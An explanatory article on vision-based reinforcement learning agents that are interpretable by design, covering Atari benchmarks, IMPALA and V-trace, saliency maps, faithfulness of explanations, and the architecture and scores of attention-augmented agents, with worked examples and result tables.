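# Vision-based agents that explain their actions with attention maps and prototypes

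## What it means for an agent that acts on images to be interpretable by design

A vision-based agent is a computer program that receives images and chooses an action in response to each one. Some agents play video games from the pixels on the screen, and others steer a car using images from a camera. Nearly all of them rely on a neural network with a million or more adjustable numbers, which are set through trial and error during training. Such an agent is called a black box because nobody can tell from these numbers why it took a particular action, such as turning left.

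An agent that acts on images is inherently interpretable, or interpretable by design, if its network is built so that a person can inspect some step between image and action. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from a separate procedure, run after training, that leaves the agent unchanged. In an agent that is interpretable by design, the step to inspect may be an attention module, which produces a set of weights over regions of the image, or a prototype layer, which produces a set of similarity scores between the present scene and stored examples. Judging either device requires some knowledge of how an ordinary agent works and of what would make an explanation true.

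### Playing Pong from pixels

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth across the screen. The agent moves one paddle and the game's program moves the other. Many times a second, the agent receives a frame and chooses to move up, move down or stay. It gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when the ball gets past its own paddle. These points are the reward, and the agent learns from them alone, without being told what a ball is or which move was right. Learning from reward in this way is called reinforcement learning.

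*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) uses a typical network that is small enough to describe in full. A preliminary step converts each frame to greyscale and shrinks it to 80 by 80 pixels. Four convolutional layers follow, each of which slides 32 small filters over the picture and records where each filter's pattern occurs. These layers form the encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called the latent representation. The list goes into an LSTM, a layer with a memory that carries 256 numbers over from frame to frame. The last layer outputs one raw score for each possible action and one extra number. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, which make up the policy, the rule by which the agent acts. The extra number is the value function, the agent's estimate of the total reward still to come, with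 distant rewards counting for less than near ones.

Training uses the value estimate to adjust the policy. A move that leads to more reward than the estimate predicted becomes more probable in similar situations, and a move that leads to less becomes less probable. Researchers call the policy the actor and the value estimate the critic. The LSTM's memory helps because a single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. Many Atari agents have no LSTM and instead take in the last few frames together, a method that *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) lists as frame stacking.

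*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) made Atari games a common test bed, and *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented the first deep network to learn control directly from pixels. By 2020, a single method had succeeded on 57 games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Researchers who study explanations still use Atari because the games take little compute to run, are easy to modify, and are familiar enough for a person to judge what the agent should be doing.

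### IMPALA, V-trace and how to read a score

Learning by trial and error takes a lot of play. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) describes a training system that separates playing from learning. Many copies of the agent, called actors, play at the same time. Each actor fetches the latest network, plays a fixed number of steps, and sends a central learner a record of its observations, actions and rewards, along with the probability its policy gave each action. The learner updates the network using batches of these records. The fastest configuration processed 250,000 frames a second. DeepMind later used this system to train its attention-augmented agent, the subject of the next section.

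Because of this separation, the learner has usually made several more updates by the time a record arrives, so the record reflects a slightly outdated policy rather than the current one. V-trace corrects for this by dividing each recorded action's probability under the current policy by its probability under the old one. Suppose an actor moved its paddle up when its policy gave that move a 50% chance, and the current policy gives it only 10%. The ratio is 0.2, so the gap between the value estimate and what then happened gets a fifth of its full weight. If the current policy gives the move 90%, the ratio is 1.8, which V-trace caps at 1. Without a cap, multiplying several large ratios together would make the estimates swing wildly.

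V-trace then adds up the weighted surprises along the record to get a new target for the value function. A late surprise affects the estimate for an earlier moment only to the extent that the current policy would also have been likely to take the actions in between. When the old and current policies are the same, every weight is 1 and the method becomes ordinary learning from several steps at once. Capping how far surprises carry back affects only the speed of learning, but capping the surprises themselves makes the learner estimate the value of a policy between the old one and the current one.

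How much this matters depends on the task. Espeholt and colleagues trained agents on five three-dimensional tasks with and without the V-trace correction. The average score was 43.8 with V-trace and 16.1 without correction in a fruit-collecting task, and 31.3 against 5.0 in laser tag. The gap was smaller in a water maze, at 46.8 against 40.3. In that task, a cruder correction that reweights only the policy update, one step at a time, did better than V-trace. When the researchers mixed older records into the training, which worsened the mismatch, V-trace did better than the cruder correction on four of the five tasks.

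Raw scores mean little across games, since one game hands out points singly and another by the thousand. Researchers therefore report a human-normalised score, which puts random play at 0% and a human reference player at 100%:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In Pong, random play averages −20.7 points and the human reference score is 14.6, according to the table in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). For *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a conventional deep agent, which averaged 16.4. The agent scored 37.1 points above random play, compared with 35.3 for the human, so its human-normalised score is about 105%.

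Averages of such scores can mislead because a few games can dominate them. In Breakout, the human reference is only 28.8 points above random play, so an agent that scores 290 reaches 1,000%. When Espeholt and colleagues trained one network on all 57 games at once, its mean score was 176.9% and its median was 59.7%. The human reference also varies between papers. For Boxing, it is 12.1 in the 2026 table, while Delfosse and colleagues use 4.3. Their deep agent's score of 90.3 is roughly 750% with the first reference and 2,150% with the second.

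### Perturbation saliency

An agent's score doesn't show what in the image it bases its actions on. One way to find out, used by Greydanus and colleagues, is to blur a small spot of the current frame, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. They chose a blur because it removes detail without adding anything new, whereas a grey square would add edges that the network might react to. If the spot covers the ball in Pong, the blur makes the ball's exact position uncertain.

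Let $I_{1:t}$ stand for the frames up to the present, $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with the latest one blurred around the pixel $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ for the raw action scores before the softmax. The saliency of that pixel for the policy is half the squared change:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

If the raw scores for up, down and stay are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and the blur shifts them to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.1, the changes are 1, 1 and 0 in size. Their squares add up to 2, and the saliency is half of that, 1. Using the value estimate instead of the action scores gives a separate map for the critic. To save time, the team computed the measure only at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network on an 80 by 80 frame, and enlarged the result into a heatmap over the game, called a saliency map.

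To test the method, the researchers added a few bright pixels to the top of each frame. For some agents, these pixels encoded the move an expert agent favoured; for others, they were random. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart from their play alone, but could do so immediately from the saliency maps, which showed that the agents with real hints depended on the hint pixels.

This is decent evidence that the blur can find a region that dominates a decision. As Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) note in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, it is also the only case in which the team could verify a map, because they had inserted the answer themselves. In ordinary play, nobody has independent knowledge of how the network actually works, so there is nothing to check the heatmap against.

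The measure also registers a change when a blur raises all the raw scores by the same amount, even though this leaves the probabilities unchanged. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, object that a perturbation map cannot reveal decisions that rest on something absent from the frame. If an agent moves forward because no enemy is in sight, for example, there is no enemy to blur. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps of Atari agents, and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

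### Rudin's case for building the explanation in

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black-box models post hoc is a mistake when the stakes are high. The central argument is that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be equivalent to it, making the black box unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its user does not know which. For example, if it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are false.

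Even an explanation that agrees with a model's predictions can be wrong about how the model made them. Rudin gives the example of software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. The software may use only age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the American data. An explanation model that used race could then reproduce most of the predictions, even though the software did not use race. For images, Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two heatmaps, one for the evidence that it is a husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two heatmaps look essentially the same. A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network does with them.

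Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models perform worse, calling it a myth. Rudin argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand. The evidence Rudin cites is strong for tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of prior offences, but more limited for images. The image evidence consists mainly of prototype networks for classifying pictures, which were "approximately as accurate" as the black boxes they came from but harder to train. None of the evidence concerns agents that act over time, so experiments are still needed to show whether an agent can be readable without playing worse.

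The central argument also has less force against saliency maps than against stand-in models, whose predictions can disagree with the original model's. A saliency map doesn't predict actions, and its main fault is that it leaves information out.

Interpretability is a matter of degree. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones with only a light constraint on their form. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works that directly learn an understandable policy in the form of a hierarchy of sub-tasks, a set of rules, a decision tree, a graph, an equation or a program. Agents with attention modules or prototype layers are much nearer the lightly constrained end. Their encoders are as opaque as any other, but their actions depend on the attention weights or similarity scores they display, whereas a saliency map could be removed without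 affecting what the agent does.

### Where, compared with what, and why

Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know where the agent looked, which a saliency or attention map can indicate, or what it compared the scene with. The bird classifier that Rudin describes gives the second kind of explanation. It matches parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the bird's head with a typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to classify the bird. The Prototype-Wrapper Network applies this idea to agents, with actions in place of bird species. A viewer then learns which example influenced the action, but not in what respect that example resembles the current scene.

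Explaining why the agent acted is harder, because a reason has to imply what the agent would have done if something had been different. Delfosse and colleagues built agents that can give such reasons. These agents first extract objects and the relations between them, then choose an action with a decision tree. In a skiing game, one agent turned right because the horizontal distance to the left flag was greater than 15 pixels. If the distance had been different, the tree would show which action the agent would have taken.

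People who look at a heatmap tend to supply their own explanation of why the agent acted as it did. Greydanus and colleagues saw that as the ball approached, their Pong agent depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it was exploiting the game's predictability with a rehearsed series of moves. That may well be right, but they inferred it from a map that shows only a bright paddle.

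### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard terms for this gap come from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues found that importance maps of conventional deep agents marked the ball and both paddles, as a person would hope. They then made the opponent's paddle invisible, while it went on playing as before. The agents could no longer return the ball, and their scores fell to the level of random play. The opponent's program follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%, and the agents had learned to base their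 moves on that paddle.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that performance also drops when the opponent stays visible but behaves differently, so the problem is probably not just that a screen with a missing paddle looks unlike anything in training. When Delfosse and colleagues withheld the opponent's position from their own decision-tree agent during training, it learned to play both the normal game and the one with the invisible paddle. The maps were not wrong to highlight the opponent's paddle, since it did matter, but they also highlighted the ball, and viewers assumed the familiar explanation.

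The problem extends beyond Pong. Blüml and colleagues altered 15 Atari games, mostly to make them easier, and tested people and agents on them without further practice. People improved on 13 of the games, while agents trained with IMPALA lost more than half their performance on 10. A human-normalised score above 100% is therefore poor evidence that an agent chooses its actions for the reasons a human would.

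Showing explanations to people and asking whether they look right cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge faithfulness this way would already understand the model and not need the explanation. A proper test intervenes, for instance by erasing the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect the results to be a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs.

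They ask for the same tests when the explanation is part of the model. They call inherent interpretability "a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Their example is attention in language models, which some researchers assumed was interpretable by construction until later experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness.

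## How an attention module is built into an IMPALA agent

The Atari agent that Mott and colleagues trained at DeepMind in 2019 has an attention module between its vision network and the part that chooses actions. All the information the agent takes from the current frame passes through this module. Laying the module's weights over the frame as a heatmap produces an attention map.

The vision network turns the frame into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes what is there. The agent's memory produces four queries, which are also lists of numbers. Each query gives every cell a weight based on how well they match, and these weights form an attention map. For each query, the module returns the weighted average of the cells' contents, and the agent uses the four averages to choose its action. A query, its map and its average together make up an attention head.

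Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, reused the module in an image classifier and shortened its description, "soft, sequential, spatial, top-down attention", to S3TA. The attention is soft because every cell gets some weight, and sequential because the module reads the image repeatedly. It is spatial because the weights are spread over positions in the image, and top-down because the queries come from the agent's memory, not from the current image.

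### From the frame to a grid of cells

The agent receives a colour frame 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with three numbers per pixel, or 100,800 numbers in all. The first convolutional layer has 32 filters, each covering 8 by 8 pixels and moving four pixels at a time. The second has 64 filters, each covering 4 by 4 positions in the first layer's output and moving two positions at a time. Together they shrink the picture about eightfold in each direction, to a grid of 27 rows and 20 columns, or 540 cells. (The paper's main text mentions three convolutional layers, but its appendix lists these two, which are enough to produce a grid of that size.)

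Next comes a ConvLSTM, a memory layer that keeps the layout of the picture. An ordinary LSTM carries a single list of numbers from frame to frame. The ConvLSTM carries 128 numbers for each cell, and it updates them using the new features and the old memory in the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. This lets a cell hold a trace of a ball that has just passed. If $X_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $m_t$ is the ConvLSTM's memory after that frame, the whole vision network computes

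$$(G_t,\, m_t) = f_\theta(X_t,\, m_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and the output grid $G_t$ has 27 × 20 × 128 entries.

After the two convolutional layers, each cell draws on a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, but neighbouring cells are only 8 pixels apart, so their patches overlap. The ConvLSTM widens each patch to 36 by 36 pixels, and its memory can carry information one cell further at every step. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, point out that this overlap means a single object can leave features in several cells. A bright cell on the attention map therefore marks a general area of the screen rather than an exact spot.

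### Keys, values and the spatial basis

The agent splits the 128 numbers in each cell into a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120. The key determines how well the cell matches a query, and the value is what the cell contributes to the result. During training, the vision network learns what these numbers should represent.

The agent then appends the same 64 numbers to both the key and the value of a cell, which brings the key to 72 numbers and the value to 184. These extra numbers are the spatial basis. They depend only on where the cell is in the grid, and training never changes them. Each is the product of one wave running down the grid and one running across it. For a pair of cosine waves with frequencies $u$ and $v$, the number at row $i$ and column $j$ is

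$$S_{u,v}(i,j) = \cos\left(\frac{\pi u i}{h}\right)\cos\left(\frac{\pi v j}{w}\right)$$

where $h = 27$ and $w = 20$ are the grid's height and width. There are four even and four odd waves in each direction, and pairing every vertical wave with every horizontal one gives 8 × 8 = 64 numbers per cell.

If both frequencies are 1, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.71, or about 0.35, at row 9 and column 5. At row 9 and column 15, it gives −0.35, so this number separates the left of the grid from the right. But row 18 and column 15 also gives 0.35, so one pair of waves cannot identify a cell, although the 64 numbers together can.

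The agent needs the spatial basis because the module ends by adding up the weighted cells. Without the basis, if the cells' contents changed places, their weights would move with them and the sum would stay the same. The rest of the agent could learn that there was a ball on the screen but hardly anything about where it was. A convolutional network may pick up some information about absolute position on its own, but Mott and colleagues expect this ability to be limited.

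### Queries that come from memory

The part of the agent that chooses actions contains an ordinary LSTM with a memory of 256 numbers. A small three-layer network, the query network $Q_\psi$, turns the state of this LSTM at the previous step into 288 numbers, which make up four queries of 72 numbers each:

$$\boldsymbol{q}^1, \ldots, \boldsymbol{q}^4 = Q_\psi(\boldsymbol{s}_{\text{LSTM}}(t-1))$$

The agent computes its queries from the previous step's state, before the current frame arrives, so the frame can change the attention map only by changing the keys. In the more familiar self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same input.

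To compare a query with a cell, the module multiplies each number in the query by the corresponding number in the cell's key and adds up the products. The result for head $n$ is the cell's attention logit:

$$\tilde{A}^n_{i,j} = \sum_{l=1}^{72} q^n_l K_{i,j,l}$$

A spatial softmax then turns the 540 logits into positive weights that add up to 1, which form the attention map:

$$A^n_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\tilde{A}^n_{i,j})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(\tilde{A}^n_{i',j'})}$$

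Finally, the module multiplies every cell's value by the cell's weight and adds up the results. For each of the 184 channels $c$, this gives one number in the answer vector:

$$a^n_c = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{i,j} V_{i,j,c}$$

The first 8 numbers of a query correspond to the learned key and the other 64 to the spatial basis, so each logit is the sum of a content part and a position part. Mott and colleagues call these "what" and "where". If the position part of the query is zero, the module finds matching content anywhere on the screen, and the spatial numbers in the answer indicate where it was. If the content part is zero, the module reads a chosen place, and the answer contains the content found there. A query that uses both parts could pick out enemies in the top left corner.

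The content and position parts can be compared at each cell because each is a sum. Mott and colleagues coloured their maps red where content dominated and blue where position did, and the colour reached full strength when one part contributed ten times as much to the weight as the other. In the racing game Enduro, one head followed the player's car and the score mainly by content, while another mostly used position to pick out the road just ahead of the car.

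### An example with four cells

For example, a grid might have two rows and two columns, with a ball in the top left cell, a paddle in the top right and nothing in the bottom two. Each key might have only two numbers, the first high for balls and the second high for paddles, so that the ball's cell has the key (2, 0), the paddle's cell has (0, 1) and the empty cells have (0, 0). If the query is (2, 1), the logit is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4 for the ball's cell, 1 for the paddle's cell and 0 for the empty cells.

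The exponentials of 4, 1, 0 and 0 are 54.6, 2.7, 1 and 1, which add up to 59.3. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. The ball's logit is three higher than the paddle's, so its weight is about twenty times as large.

Now let each value contain one number for content and two for position. The content number is 10 for the ball, 2 for the paddle and 0 for an empty cell. The first position number is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the second is +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom. These simple signs stand in for the waves of the real basis. With the unrounded weights, the answer is:

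- content: 0.920 × 10 + 0.046 × 2 ≈ 9.3
- left or right: 0.920 − 0.046 + 0.017 − 0.017 ≈ 0.87
- top or bottom: 0.920 + 0.046 − 0.017 − 0.017 ≈ 0.93

The answer (9.3, 0.87, 0.93) amounts to "a ball, near the top left", with a trace of the paddle mixed in.

If the ball moves to the bottom right and leaves its old cell empty, its weight moves with it. The content number is still 9.3, but the position numbers become −0.93 and −0.87. Without the position numbers, the two situations would give identical answers, and the agent could not tell whether to move its paddle up or down.

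On the real grid, a query has to single out its target much more sharply. If one cell had a logit of 4 and the other 539 had 0, that cell would get only about 9% of the weight. To get 90%, it would need a logit of about 8.5. If all the logits were equal, each cell would have a weight of 1/540, and the answer would be an average of the whole screen, which a ball occupying one cell would barely affect. Training therefore pushes the agent to learn queries that concentrate the weight on what matters for the score.

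A head applies the same weight to all the numbers in a cell's value, so it cannot take one feature from one part of the screen and another from somewhere else. Zoran and colleagues note that this pushes the vision network to keep features that belong together in the same place. An ordinary image classifier typically averages each channel separately over the whole picture, which can lose information about which features occurred together.

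### From four answers to an action

The four answers hold 4 × 184 = 736 numbers, of which 480 describe content and 256 describe position. The vision network's output has 69,120 numbers. Mott and colleagues call the module a bottleneck because it passes on about a hundredth as many numbers as it receives.

The agent combines the 736 numbers with the 288 numbers of the queries, its previous action and its previous reward. The queries carry no new information about the frame, but they help in interpreting the answers, since the same content could mean different things depending on what the query was matching. Two layers, of 512 and 256 units, condense all this and pass it to the LSTM. Leaving out those layers and the previous action and reward, the step is

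$$o(t),\, \boldsymbol{s}_{\text{LSTM}}(t) = \text{LSTM}_\phi(\boldsymbol{a}^1, \ldots, \boldsymbol{a}^4,\, \boldsymbol{q}^1, \ldots, \boldsymbol{q}^4,\, \boldsymbol{s}_{\text{LSTM}}(t-1))$$

The last layers take the LSTM's output $o(t)$ and compute the value estimate and a raw score for each action. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the agent picks an action, which the game repeats for four frames. The agent then computes the next four queries from the new LSTM state.

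The attention map is a necessary step in computing the action, but the vision network before it and the LSTM after it remain opaque. Both also have memory, so an action can depend on something the agent saw several frames earlier, which the current map may not show.

The core of the module takes four lines of code in Lovering's (2019) reimplementation for a reproducibility challenge, described in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*: one line makes the queries, two compute the attention maps and one reads out the values. That version resets both memories to zero at the start of each game.

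The agent learns where to look without being shown. Because the softmax weights vary smoothly, the IMPALA learner can calculate how a small change in any query or key would affect the policy, and it adjusts them together with the rest of the network. Each update uses 32 recorded sequences of 50 steps each. Mott and colleagues clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, so a large reward in a game counts no more than a single point. They tried combinations of learning settings on six games and kept the one that did best on the most games.

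### Scores on 57 games

Mott and colleagues trained a separate attention agent for each of 57 Atari games and compared it with two agents without an attention module. In the feedforward baseline, the vision network feeds directly into the policy and value estimate. The LSTM baseline adds a 256-unit LSTM between the vision network and these outputs, and the LSTM also receives the previous action and reward. The results are from 2019 and don't show how well agents play Atari today. The table gives human-normalised scores, with six games chosen to show how widely the results varied.

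| | Feedforward baseline | LSTM baseline | Attention agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median of 57 games | 284.5% | 45.0% | 407.1% |
| Mean of 57 games | 1,479.5% | 1,222.0% | 1,649.0% |
| Amidar | 50.9% | 2.7% | 1,138.9% |
| Asteroids | 75.3% | 545.8% | 626.3% |
| Berzerk | 39.8% | 353.6% | 1,844.3% |
| Battle Zone | 151.9% | 216.2% | 2.1% |
| Chopper Command | 5,885.2% | 8,622.1% | 12.3% |
| Kangaroo | 178.9% | 174.1% | 0.6% |

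The attention agent's median score is clearly higher than the feedforward baseline's, but it did better in 26 games, worse in 26 and tied in five. Its median is higher because some of its largest gains came in games where the baseline had done badly. In Amidar, Asteroids and Berzerk, the score rose from below the human reference to several times above it, which moved those games from the lower half of the ranking to the upper half. Many of its losses left a game in the same half. In Breakout, for instance, it scored 2,284.2% against the baseline's 2,963.5%, a drop that did not affect the median.

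The LSTM baseline is a poor basis for comparison. In 19 games it scored below 30% while the feedforward baseline scored above 100%. In Pong, the scores were 2.0% and 118.1%. Yet the LSTM baseline exceeded 5,000% in several other games. These scores look more like the result of training that failed completely in many games than of a mediocre agent, so the gap between 45.0% and 407.1% is probably weak evidence about the effect of attention.

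The attention agent's worst results, in Battle Zone, Chopper Command and Kangaroo, are hard to explain. Both baselines did well in these games, so IMPALA training can succeed in them, and Battle Zone was one of the six games that Mott and colleagues used to choose the attention agent's settings. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, asked why the agent could ever do much worse than a baseline, since it could always spread its attention evenly. But evenly spread attention averages the whole screen, which loses the local detail that most games require.

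The module may also make it harder for the agent to start learning. A reward can strengthen the link between an object and an action only if the agent gave that object some weight when it acted. If its early queries miss the object, the agent has little to learn from. This could explain scores near zero, but no published experiment tests it.

A good score also doesn't guarantee a readable map. *pay attention to windows*, the project page for Pham and Cangelosi's paper, lists four games in which the attention agent's maps looked almost random. The agent scored 743.6% in Boxing, 643.9% in Crazy Climber, 64.1% in Ice Hockey and 12.3% in Chopper Command, though the page describes its performance in all four as good. This is modest evidence, because Pham and Cangelosi were promoting a rival design and judged the maps by eye. But an almost random map in Chopper Command would fit with an agent that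 never learned what to attend to.

### Why the comparison does not isolate attention

The attention agent differs from the baselines in more than its attention module. Both baselines use the deeper IMPALA vision network, which has 15 convolutional layers with shortcut connections. The attention agent has two plain convolutional layers followed by a ConvLSTM, which neither baseline has. A difference in scores could therefore come from the attention, the ConvLSTM's memory or the convolutional layers.

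These differences do not all favour the attention agent. When Espeholt and colleagues trained a separate IMPALA agent for each game, the mean score was 957.6% with the deep vision network and 466.4% with a shallow one. The attention agent's plain convolutional layers should therefore have been a handicap, and the module may have contributed more than the scores suggest. But the ConvLSTM may also have contributed much of the gain. Testing an agent with the same vision network and no attention module would have helped to separate these effects, but Mott and colleagues did not report one.

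Zoran and colleagues came closer to a like-for-like comparison in image classification. They used ResNet-152, a standard 152-layer network, both on its own and as the vision network for the attention module, though for the module they altered it to produce a grid of 28 by 28 cells instead of 7 by 7. They then attacked both classifiers by changing the pixels slightly, step by step, to force a wrong label. An attention version that read the image 16 times was more accurate after 1,000 attack steps than the plain network was after 100. Even two readings brought a significant improvement, although the first query comes before the classifier has seen anything. This supports the view that the module changes what a network relies on, but resisting these attacks is a different task from scoring points in a game.

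Attention also looks less helpful when one agent has to play every game. Mott and colleagues trained a single attention agent on all 57 games at once and compared it with a feedforward agent trained the same way. The attention agent did worse in 34 games, better in 22 and the same in one. In Pong, it scored 2.1%, compared with 55.3% for the feedforward agent. The vision network could again be the cause, or a single query network may not have learned well what to look for in so many different games.

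### Replacing the queries from memory

A second experiment gives better evidence about one part of the module because it doesn't change the vision network. Mott and colleagues trained two variants of the attention agent whose queries do not come from the LSTM. The fixed-query agent learns four queries during training and uses the same four for every frame. The L2-norm agent has no queries and weights each cell by the length of its key, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In both variants, the vision network alone controls the attention map, which is called bottom-up attention. All three agents trained for two billion steps on each of seven games.

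| | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | L2 norm of keys |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

The median score was 541.1% with queries from memory, 274.7% with fixed queries and 274.5% with the L2 norm. Both of the lower medians are the agents' scores in Enduro, where all three agents did equally well, so the individual games are more informative. Mott and colleagues report significant drops in six of the seven games when the queries no longer came from memory, but their figures show drops in only five, because Enduro is a tie. In those five games, the original agent scored at least 1.4 times as much as either variant.

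Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots at fish and other enemies, is the exception. The fixed-query agent scored 1,435.9%, about 50 times the original agent's 28.2%. Mott and colleagues suggest that the enemies appear in such a regular pattern that the game needs little sequential decision-making. That is plausible, but the original agent scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the 57-game comparison, and the other six games differ much less between the two sets of results. One poor training run could explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it, since the fixed-query agent's score is also far above 546.5%.

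A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the experiment removes two abilities at once. Queries from memory can reflect the state of the whole game and change from one moment to the next, but fixed queries can do neither, so the drop in scores does not show which ability matters. The reviewer proposed adding an agent whose attention changes over time on a learned schedule but ignores what has happened in the game.

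The existing variants answer part of this objection. Their attention maps change over time because the keys change with every frame and the ConvLSTM carries information forward. But the ConvLSTM passes information only between neighbouring cells, so an event in one corner of the screen cannot quickly affect the attention given to another. The LSTM receives answers from the whole screen and can use them to change all four queries at the next step. The advantage therefore more likely comes from this wider view of the game, though only an experiment like the one the reviewer proposed could separate it from the effect of changing queries.

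## Other ways to build attention into a visual agent

Mott and colleagues' module averages the image into a few short lists of numbers before the agent acts. Other researchers have multiplied each part of the image by a weight and passed the whole image on, or discarded most of it. These choices affect how sharp the attention map is and how well the agent plays, and they determine whether the agent could play just as well with an uninformative map.

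### Soft and hard attention in Q-networks

An early attention agent for Atari came from Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*. A Q-network estimates, for each possible action, the total reward that would follow, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In this version, convolutional layers turn an 84 by 84 greyscale frame into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding 256 numbers. A small attention network then scores each cell from its contents $v_i$ and the LSTM's previous state $h_{t-1}$. Leaving out constant terms, the score of cell $i$ is

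$$e_i = w^\top \tanh(U v_i + W h_{t-1})$$

where $w$, $U$ and $W$ hold numbers that the network learns. A softmax turns the scores into weights.

With soft attention, the LSTM receives the weighted average of all 49 cells. With hard attention, it receives only one cell, drawn at random using the weights as probabilities. If the ball's cell has a weight of 0.6, the soft agent's LSTM receives a blend that is 60% the ball's cell on every step, while the hard agent's LSTM receives the ball's cell alone on about 60% of steps and another cell on the rest.

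The hard version gives a cleaner explanation because the other 48 cells contribute nothing to the LSTM's input, but it is harder to train. *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments* (2016) explains that gradient methods can train soft attention directly but not a random choice of location. Sorokin and colleagues therefore used a trial-and-error rule that makes a location more likely if choosing it led to more reward than expected. Because this signal is noisy, they started from the soft agent's trained convolutional layers and used the soft average on about half of the training steps.

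The table shows the best average score each agent reached at any point in training.

| | Plain Q-network | With LSTM | Hard attention | Soft attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 241 | 72 | 20 | 11 |
| Seaquest | 1,284 | 1,421 | 3,005 | 7,263 |
| Space Invaders | 916 | 571 | 558 | 650 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 181 | 128 | 197 |
| Gopher | 1,976 | 3,512 | 2,510 | 5,356 |

In Seaquest, the hard agent never learned that the submarine has to surface for air. In Breakout, both attention agents failed almost completely, probably more because of problems training the LSTM than because of attention. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) later trained a version without the LSTM, using a different learning algorithm called PPO. It scored 601 in Breakout, against 618 for a network without attention, even though this design averages without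 a spatial basis to preserve the ball's position. The averaging design still did badly elsewhere, scoring 701 against 6,949 in Beam Rider.

### Weighting the grid without averaging it

*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) added a "region-sensitive module" to Rainbow, a Q-network that combines several improvements in training. The module multiplies each cell's features by a weight but doesn't add the cells together, so the later layers still receive a full grid that preserves the position of each feature. Yang and colleagues reported state-of-the-art scores with a quarter of the usual training frames. But when Nikulin and colleagues trained the same module with PPO, a different learning algorithm, it scored lower than the unmodified network in five of six games.

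Nikulin and colleagues' own module also keeps the grid. It computes each cell's weight with the SoftPlus function, $\ln(1 + e^x)$, which is always positive. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so one cell's weight can rise without lowering the others. Forcing the weights to add up to 1 lowered the average score from 5,421 to 3,409 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 2,440 to 1,161 in Seaquest.

They tried the module on two vision networks. Sparse FLS uses the standard convolutional layers and gives a coarse map. Dense FLS uses smaller, more closely spaced patches and gives a much sharper map. For each network and game, they trained five agents and tested each agent on 8,192 episodes.

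| | No attention | Sparse FLS | Sparse FLS, cells added up | Dense FLS, cells added up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
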